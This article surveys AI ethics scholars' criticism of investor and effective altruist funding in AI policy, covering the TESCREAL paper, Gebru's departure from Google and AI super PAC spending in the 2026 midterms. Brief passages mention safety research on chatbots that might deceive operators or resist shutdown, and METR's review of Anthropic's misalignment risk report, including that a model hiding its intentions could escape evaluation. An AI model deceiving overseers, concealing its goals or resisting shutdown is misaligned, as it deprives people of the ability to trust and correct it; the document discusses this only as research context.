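# AI Ethics Scholars' Critique of Venture Capital and Effective Altruist Money in AI Policy

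## Who are these critics, and which two camps do they reject?

AI ethics scholars study the harms that artificial intelligence already causes, such as biased decisions, badly paid labour, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some of the best known, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, also argue that private money from two camps distorts AI policy. The first camp is technology investors, who mostly want few rules for AI. The second is donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, who pay for research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Investors and safety advocates already accuse each other of acting out of financial interest, so the scholars are criticising both sides of an existing dispute.

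### Investors and donors

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Most of those companies fail, and a fund earns its return from the few that grow very large, so a law that holds back those few directly reduces the fund's return. Some investors are also accelerationists by philosophy, meaning they want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. This camp has allies in the Trump administration, and several super PACs campaign for its cause. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* names Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump as backers of these committees.

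Effective altruism (EA) began as an idea about charity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. EA's interest in AI comes mainly from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that if future people could vastly outnumber the eight billion now alive, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction may outweigh a large benefit to people today. They call such dangers existential risks, a term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and many of them rank advanced AI among the greatest.

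AI safety advocates want rules and research to prevent such a catastrophe. Forlini describes how many effective altruists have joined them, and how a good number went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do humanity great good or destroy it. The most influential donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose grant-maker Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. AI safety also has supporters outside effective altruism. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders and labour unions supported a recent declaration of AI policy priorities, though The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

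Outsiders often mix up AI safety and AI ethics, since people in both fields worry about AI. A safety researcher might test whether a chatbot would deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. An ethics scholar studying the same chatbot would be more likely to ask whose writing it was trained on, what the people who labelled its training data earned, and which groups it misrepresents.

### The accusations

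The best-known statement of the investors' case is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long essay that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published on the firm's website in June 2023. Andreessen (2023) borrowed a scheme that economists apply to the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" made fortunes once legal sales stopped. In the AI version, the Baptists truly fear for humanity's survival, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals.

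The argument is clever because it does not require anyone to lie. The Baptists provide moral cover, even when they are right, and the bootleggers profit. Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Politicians sold it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger afterward. The example is weaker than he suggests, because growth after a law does not show that the law caused it.

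He then stretched the second category, writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". The professions he named were "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher", so the ethics scholars face the same accusation as people they have spent years opposing. Andreessen conceded that attacking motives is not enough, and most of the essay argues against the feared harms one by one. In July, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying more bluntly on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", with barriers to entry that a firm needs "fleets of lawyers" to overcome.

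By September 2026 the target had shifted from companies to effective altruism as a belief system. In mid-September the Department of War posted, "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which he said served to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who called its ideology "dangerous". These complaints concern loyalty and belief much more than money. Forlini reads them as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, at a time when the administration feared that it would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would sink the stock market. If that was the aim, it had not worked by late September. She reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and that 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll saw at least a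 moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

David Sacks brought the argument back to money by calling Dario Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that ought to restrain it. Sacks co-chairs the president's science and technology council and was a venture investor before he entered government. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the plan on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main parts: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI labs, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build the next one, and a government power to block training or release.

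His reasoning rests on fixed costs. A large lab with one family of models pays for an audit once and spreads the cost over enormous sales. A company that builds dozens of small custom models for business clients might have to pay for an audit of each one, with far less revenue.

How much this counts against Amodei depends on which models a law would cover. A law limited to the most powerful systems would not cover Sacks's small custom models. Safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long answered that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter to remove most guardrails. In defending a broad law this way, they more or less concede that it would burden small firms. The conduct of the big labs doesn't settle the matter either. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people,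 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposed global pact on human control. This is consistent with the labs acting as a cartel or being frightened by what they were building.

The donors are also under suspicion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the industry's super PACs accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, whose founders had promised more caution than their rivals. Both men have therefore funded the warnings and a company that the resulting rules might help. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Anthropic says good governance needs more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

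Safety advocates in turn accuse investors of opposing the rules because they own the companies that would have to obey them. This is easy to believe, since venture firms hold shares in AI start-ups, Meta and OpenAI build the systems the rules would cover, and the super PACs that these companies back want as few restrictions as possible. Andreessen's own test, whether a person gets paid for holding a view, applies to investors at least as much as to people on grants. OpenAI does not fit neatly on either side, since its leaders asked for limits in November while the company is listed among the backers of committees that campaign against such limits.

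Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping the labs is not why advocates raise the alarm. But he saw "a real risk" of many in the movement "being too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to support remedies that would hurt those companies. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that money pouring into both camps has polarised the field. Policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or fight, she said, at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need their attention.

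### The third group

Gebru and her colleagues make a complaint close to Hickok's, and theirs grew out of a dispute with an employer. Gebru was born in Addis Ababa in 1983, came to the United States as a teenager with political asylum, and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She and the researcher Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She joined Google in 2018 and co-led its AI ethics team.

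In 2020 Gebru, Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The paper described the expense and environmental harm of ever larger models, the prejudice they absorb from more text than anyone can check, and their usefulness for disinformation. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! (2026), Gebru said that she and her colleagues had also warned that readers would imagine a mind behind the text, and had asked what the field would lose by pursuing a "singular direction" of bigger and bigger models.

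Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said that she had submitted it without waiting for internal review and that it left out too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would discuss a date for leaving if Google refused to tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She maintains that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) gives the same account. Roughly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter of protest. Neither side disputes that Google tried to stop its researchers from putting its name to a critical paper on a technology it was building.

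A year later, in December 2021, Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) to work outside the influence of the large technology companies. One of its first projects used satellite images of South African townships to study the legacy of apartheid. Another, with two German institutions, documented the treatment of data workers, who label training material and moderate content. Hanna left Google's ethical AI group to join DAIR.

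Torres, by contrast, described spending ten years inside the movement that the group now attacks, much of it on AI safety, in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Gebru and Torres wrote a joint paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for a family of ideologies that they hold responsible for the race to build human-level AI. The paper appeared in a collection that brought several of these critics together.

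That collection, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, came out on 14 April 2024 as a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both have ties to the research institute Data & Society. The project began after a conference rejected a paper Burrell had submitted, though some of the reviews were useful. She asked around and found other people with papers about power in AI research that had no venue either.

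The editors then asked their authors for the reviews that earlier versions of their papers had received. Metcalf told Hendrix that reviewers repeatedly found the papers too negative about the computing community, or too sweeping about the people in it, and in effect advised the authors not to name power at all. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued in *Introduction for the special issue* that what mainstream computer science publications can print appears to be limited by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". On this view, the ability to shape discussion of the industry is itself a form of power, and the discipline's journals and conferences leave no room to describe it.

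The evidence supports a weaker claim. Burrell looked for papers that had failed to find a publisher, so the sample was almost bound to show difficulty in publishing. "Too generalizing" may be a fair criticism of a paper as well as a way to silence it. The contributors also reviewed one another's work for the special issue, which made the reviews friendlier than an outside referee's would be. *Stochastic Parrots* did appear at a computing conference in 2021, after Google had objected to it. The editors do make it plausible that there is social pressure among reviewers, who work in a field where a few companies employ many of the researchers. Google's handling of Gebru is stronger evidence, because the employer intervened directly.

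Burrell told Hendrix that none of the contributors wanted to stop building technology, and she called the choice between technology and no technology a false one. She favored ordinary engineering because a tool that only diagnoses a disease, for example, is easier to understand and control than a system meant to answer every question. Metcalf also hoped for a "more mundane" future focused on problems people have now.

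Bender and Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025), an attack on the AI industry's marketing, for general readers. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. She treats it as an idea that people have used since the 1950s to allocate resources and organise how they relate to one another. On 30 September 2026, Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, for challenging concentrated power in AI.

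These scholars hold that money from both investors and effective altruists pulls AI policy towards the interests and forecasts of people who build very powerful AI or expect it soon, and away from the people existing systems already harm. They want lawmakers to start with those harms and not let either group of funders decide which questions about AI deserve an answer.

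## What does the TESCREAL paper argue, and does the grouping hold?

Technology investors and safety donors oppose each other in most fights over AI law, so critics who blame both have to explain what they share. Gebru and Torres tried to do this in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in First Monday in April 2024, by asking which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that could do most or all human intellectual work. They argue that a single movement started the race, that its ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that billionaires on both sides of the regulation fight have funded it. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes their evidence as the writings of the movement's leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and related movements.

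### Seven overlapping ideologies

The acronym began as a way to shorten a draft, because listing each person's ties to the various movements had become unmanageable. In the discussion transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The summary below follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which reconstructs the paper for general readers.

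| Ideology | Central belief | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Humans should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley; Bostrom and David Pearce of the World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit through technology and free markets | Max More, Extropy Institute |
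| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself in a runaway loop, and human history will break in two | Ray Kurzweil; Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and sentient machines should spread through space and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and good reasoners should attend to AI | Yudkowsky, founder of the LessWrong forum |
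| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill and Toby Ord, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

The overlap among the leaders is easy to confirm. Yudkowsky, for example, was an extropian, founded the Singularity Institute with more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and then founded LessWrong. But leaders are a biased sample, because someone who belongs to five groups makes them look like a single group. None of the paper's methods could show how many ordinary effective altruists want to become posthuman.

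### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock. Its supporters wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. He wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity.

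Early eugenicists could change a population only over generations, by influencing who had children. Genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering a person directly. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that relies on this newer method. Its defenders call it "liberal eugenics" because individuals would choose their own enhancements, whereas states once forced people to be sterilised. Torres told Truthdig that it would probably restrict freedom in practice.

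Gebru, who came to the subject through AI, said she had long noticed eugenic undertones in the field but expected any link between eugenics and AGI to be indirect. Then she read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited in 2007, and found what she called a direct link in Goertzel's wish to create "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity.

The paper also argues that the old prejudices survived along with the ideas. Globaia lists some of its evidence:

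- In 1996, leading figures on the extropians' mailing list ranked races by "intelligence", while other members worried that the press would brand them neo-Nazis.
- In 2002, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the clever, in a list of existential risks.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric for scoring people partly by IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points. The metric gave low value to people working on poverty or climate and the highest to those working on AI.

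The scoring metric is the most damaging evidence because a central institution designed it recently. But it was a test, not a policy, and emails from 1996 are poor evidence about people who joined a charity movement twenty years later.

### Paradise, doom and the donors

Pearce wrote about "paradise engineering" throughout the universe, and Kurzweil about an end to illness. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the "default outcome" of an AGI with the wrong goals is "doom", but he still thought people should build one with the right goals. Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In both predictions, AGI is the most important event in history, and the people making the prediction are the ones who must manage it.

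Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital. If each counts as much as a person alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by a probability *p* saves *p* × 10^58 lives in expectation. Torres compared this with the 1.3 billion people living in multidimensional poverty. On these figures, cutting the risk of extinction by about 1.3 × 10^-49 would matter as much as saving all of them. Few longtermists accept the calculation in this simple form, but it explains why Torres thinks longtermism makes present suffering look small.

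Gebru also described the bundle to Truthdig as a "secular religion" that suits billionaires, because it tells them to save humanity without telling them to stop being billionaires. By this reasoning, Elon Musk can regard racial discrimination in his factory as a minor concern compared with the fate of the species. She is a little unfair to effective altruism, which asks its members to give away a good part of their income, though it has been less insistent about how they earn it.

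According to Jaiswal, the paper's list of wealthy backers includes Moskovitz, Andreessen, Musk, Thiel, Altman, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. The paper puts the group's contributions at tens of billions of dollars, but the individual sums that Globaia takes from it total about $1.7 billion. The largest are $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged to OpenAI in 2015 and $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million. These sums include both grants, which are gifts, and investments, which buy a share of the company.

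Andreessen and Moskovitz seem odd to group together, because Andreessen opposes safety regulation and Moskovitz funds people who demand it. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" when an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. He meant "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who believes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had condemned the attack.

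Torres describes the split between accelerationists and doomers as a family dispute, and says such disputes "can be vicious". Accelerationists think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone and want it now, while doomers think it probably will unless people wait until they are ready. Torres says both want the same posthuman civilisation spread across space, and calls their visions of the future "more or less identical" in a line quoted on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) says that Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time. He may have been joking.

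The category therefore describes what its members hope for, or what Torres thinks they hope for, but it does not help predict how any of them will react to a bill that requires safety audits. This is a serious limitation for a critique of money in policy, because lawmakers vote on measures such as audits rather than on long-term hopes such as space colonisation.

### How much does profit explain?

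Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive fully explains most companies, such as oil firms, but is "only half of the picture" for the leading AI labs, or perhaps less. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested to make money, but the founders had other reasons. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Hassabis secured Thiel's backing after a conference on the singularity. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, then founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety. Torres restates the thesis in an encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, arguing that the AI race began as an attempt to bring about utopia.

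The account of how the labs began is persuasive, and much of it comes from the founders' own words. "Half" is a figure of speech, since nobody knows how to divide a motive into shares. Torres went further and said that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI", which is harder to believe. The paper's own history includes the 1955 workshop proposal that launched the field of AI, whose writers already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought 33 years before the Extropy Institute opened in 1988. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores the strands of AI's history that do not fit it. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, and that a powerful and often racist movement is a good reason to be upset. That reply defends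 the paper's tone but does not address the missing history.

Most of the money for the later race came from sources other than these donors. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was several times the donors' itemised contributions. Belief seems to explain who started the labs, while profit seems to explain how they grew so large. Torres accepts that many people at the labs do not share the founders' views or have never heard of them. But if belief was part of the motive, a law that only made AGI less profitable would not address that part.

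### Testing a machine with no defined job

The paper also makes an engineering argument, which does not depend on anyone's ideology, that a system meant to do anything cannot be tested the way engineers test a component. Those tests start from a specification of what the component must do and under what conditions. Gebru used to design circuits, and she told The Markup that this experience led to her paper *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed documenting training data the way electronic parts are documented. A tool that detects crop disease can be tested this way. Its makers collect photographs of healthy and sick leaves from the farms where people will use it, count the errors, and state where it fails. They could not collect a representative sample for a system meant to do anything.

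AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, requires the cognitive abilities of a "smart, well-educated human". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

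The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for tasks such as summarising academic papers and solving maths problems. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including about crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Tools with a defined task fail too. The face-analysis software that Gebru and Buolamwini studied performed badly on darker-skinned women, but they could measure the failure because the task was clear, which rather supports Gebru's point.

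In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues restated much of this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argued that the term "AGI" hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build, and that the field should choose more specific goals.

One reply is that people already test general-purpose things. Medical schools examine doctors even though they cannot test them on every possible patient, and AI developers can test for particular dangers rather than particular tasks. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report takes this approach. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

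The independent evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October 2026 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated R&D.

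METR's findings partly support Gebru and Torres's argument. METR, an outside reviewer with access to non-public material, could not get the assurance that engineers expect for a bridge or a braking system, and any assurance based on the models' weak capabilities will no longer hold as the models improve. But METR was also not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and a model that hides its intentions would be a problem even if its job were perfectly defined. A narrow system would at least have fewer ways to do damage. Relying on narrow systems would also mean giving up everything that people now use general systems for, and Gebru and Torres say much less about that.

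### Brennan's objections

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the Bay Area's rationalist community, attacked the grouping in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan first concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI and have no wish to become posthuman.

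The paper does say that some people who work on AGI reject these worldviews, and Torres has since written that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. Gebru and Torres are less careful in conversation. When Torres told Truthdig that leading longtermists had cited the work of Charles Murray, whom Torres called "a noted racist", Gebru extended the charge to "the Effective Altruists as a whole", which is the kind of generalization Brennan objects to.

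Brennan's position has also changed. In 2026, Brennan told Religion News Service that it felt dishonest to group Andreessen with the safety advocates, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of them expect it to kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If that is right, Andreessen does not hold some of the assumptions that the Asterisk essay attributed to him, and the case for including him in the bundle is weaker than Torres or Brennan had thought.

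Brennan also accuses Torres of taking thought experiments out of context. One of Torres's favourites comes from Yudkowsky, who asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or for an unimaginable number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky chose the torture. Brennan answers that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time to find out where principles break down. When a tiny chance of preventing extinction seems to justify killing people, longtermist philosophers mostly treat this as a paradox to be solved. Open Philanthropy divides its money between present and future people.

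Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions, and that "there, of course, comes the danger". Torres left longtermism partly because of this danger, after reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and asks what means could be ruled out if the end is paradise. Brennan found no sign that anyone had followed the worst of these arguments to their conclusion, and regards Bankman-Fried's fraud as one member's crime, which the rest condemned.

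I think Brennan is on firmest ground in saying that the quarrel is mostly about facts.

Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within thirty years has reason enough to worry about the eight billion people now alive, without any theory about digital descendants. People who think the danger is imaginary will put climate change or biased software first, whatever they believe about future generations.

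Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether longtermists favor human extinction. Torres told Hendrix that longtermists count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so by their definition our species could disappear without human extinction having occurred. Torres therefore calls them pro-extinctionists in the ordinary sense of the word. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met, and that a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality might still be Brennan. Philosophers have not settled what makes someone the same person, but voters who hear a call to "prevent human extinction" are entitled to know which meaning the speaker has in mind.

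### Does an idea's ancestry count against it?

Brennan's essay does not address the paper's most serious charge, the eugenics lineage. Ancestry alone cannot prove that charge, because Galton also helped found modern statistics, and an earlier version of DAIR's page on the paper links to an article about how eugenics shaped that field. Gebru's measurements of bias in face-analysis software are statistics, and nobody thinks they are eugenic. An argument from ancestry can also be made against the critics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces their talk of millenarian cults to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

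*Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* grants many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that later versions of longtermism, above all the one in Ord's book *The Precipice*, escape them. But not every later version is milder. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that one may evaluate actions while ignoring their effects in the first hundred or even thousand years.

The history of eugenics matters when a later movement repeats what was wrong with it. If that wrong was compulsion, transhumanists who want enhancement to be voluntary have abandoned it. But if it was ranking people by their supposed worth, with intelligence as the measure, a scoring system that deducts points for an average IQ continues it. Gebru and Torres need evidence that this ranking continues, and they have some. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea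 of ‘Race Science’* adds a Guardian investigation into a network promoting race science that had received years of funding from Silicon Valley. But Silicon Valley is much larger than the TESCREAL movement, and being based there doesn't show that a donor shares the movement's philosophy.

Without the lineage, the paper cannot support its claim that the AGI race is a vehicle for eugenic ideals and that this is why its products harm marginalised groups. *Stochastic Parrots* had already explained much of that harm more simply. Models learn prejudice from text that nobody has checked, and they would learn it from the same data even if their builders held no prejudiced views.

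The overlapping leadership, the founders' motives and the engineering argument all remain, as does the complaint that a company can call itself a "safety" organisation because it worries about a future catastrophe while giving little attention to the people its current products hurt. Globaia gives the case of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and their grievance does not depend on any historical link to Galton.

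## How is the money said to shape AI policy, and what does the evidence show?

The critics say investors put money into AI because chatbots look more intelligent than they are, then spend on politics to protect those investments. They say effective altruist donors pay for research and training that lead to jobs in the offices where officials write the rules. Both accounts are well documented except for the last step, that the money changes laws.

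### How hype attracts capital

*Stochastic Parrots* warned that readers would imagine a mind behind a language model's text. Bender explains that readers go beyond the words to work out what the writer meant, and that they do this by reflex even when a program produced the text. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that used a few simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. He expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychologists wanted to use it to widen access to therapy.

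Bender thinks modern chatbots exploit the same reflex with much better text, and that this "parlor trick" has been very good at attracting venture capital. She cites global AI investment of $252.3 billion in 2024. Private investors supplied $150.79 billion of it, a record and 26% more than the year before. In the first half of 2025, AI companies received 64% of all funding for American start-ups. Because both products are called "AI", a company that claims to spot criminals from photographs of their faces can also gain credibility from a chatbot built in a completely different way.

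Bender's figures show how much investment grew, but not why. Some investors may have fallen for the illusion, while others saw customers paying for tools that did useful work, such as writing software. The political half of the argument doesn't depend on the illusion, because someone with a large stake in an AI company has a reason to fight a costly law whether or not the product works as claimed. Bender's article does not cover investors' political spending, but campaign finance records do.

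### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Two rival networks spent about $61 million of that. The sums below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Public First figures stop at 22 October, shortly before the vote.

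| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit; Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million |
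| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest bet | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Three households therefore supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future raised. Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had also raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), but it does not have to name its donors. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred its own gifts from being spent on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

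Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the committee puts small sums behind candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and produces a high success rate, and then spends heavily against a few opponents. White attributes much of its power to legislators who never face its advertisements but fear they might. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

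The AI networks' opponent was Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He came second in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. Investors had helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The safety side lost this race, the most expensive contest, although it had by then spent more than its opponents nationally. Fortune (2026) puts the totals at nearly $28 million and $22 million.

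After New York the industry grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest general election effort was for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her over the whole campaign, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. It opposed Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques in Alabama, who lost in November (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

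*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democratic victory to voters' anger about data centres, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still have had an effect despite the election losses. *The Flood*, an essay by Leicht, a policy writer who sympathises with the safety side, says that congressional leaders encouraged members to take no position on AI because the money turned every race it was spent on into a fight about AI. If he is right, the two networks together made legislators less willing to discuss the subject, which the safety donors almost certainly did not want.

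In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the contest reflects the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. This account agrees with the ethics scholars' view that the public is watching two sets of owners fight, but it fits the donors to Leading the Future better than those to Public First, most of whom are anonymous.

### From research grants to Congress

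Safety donors were building influence in Washington long before they had super PACs. Gebru argued this in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which Wired published in November 2022, shortly after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She wrote that a few billionaires were paying for research, student groups and prize contests about a hypothetical AGI. Some of the same donors had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, so on her account they paid for both the technology and the experts who warned about it.

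In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, part of the First Monday special issue, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how people become such experts. They analysed four of the field's activities (online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions) and concluded that these reinforce one another. A student might read on a forum that AGI is near, get advice from a careers service in the same movement, win an essay prize, and then take a research post whose results are shared on the forum. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them.

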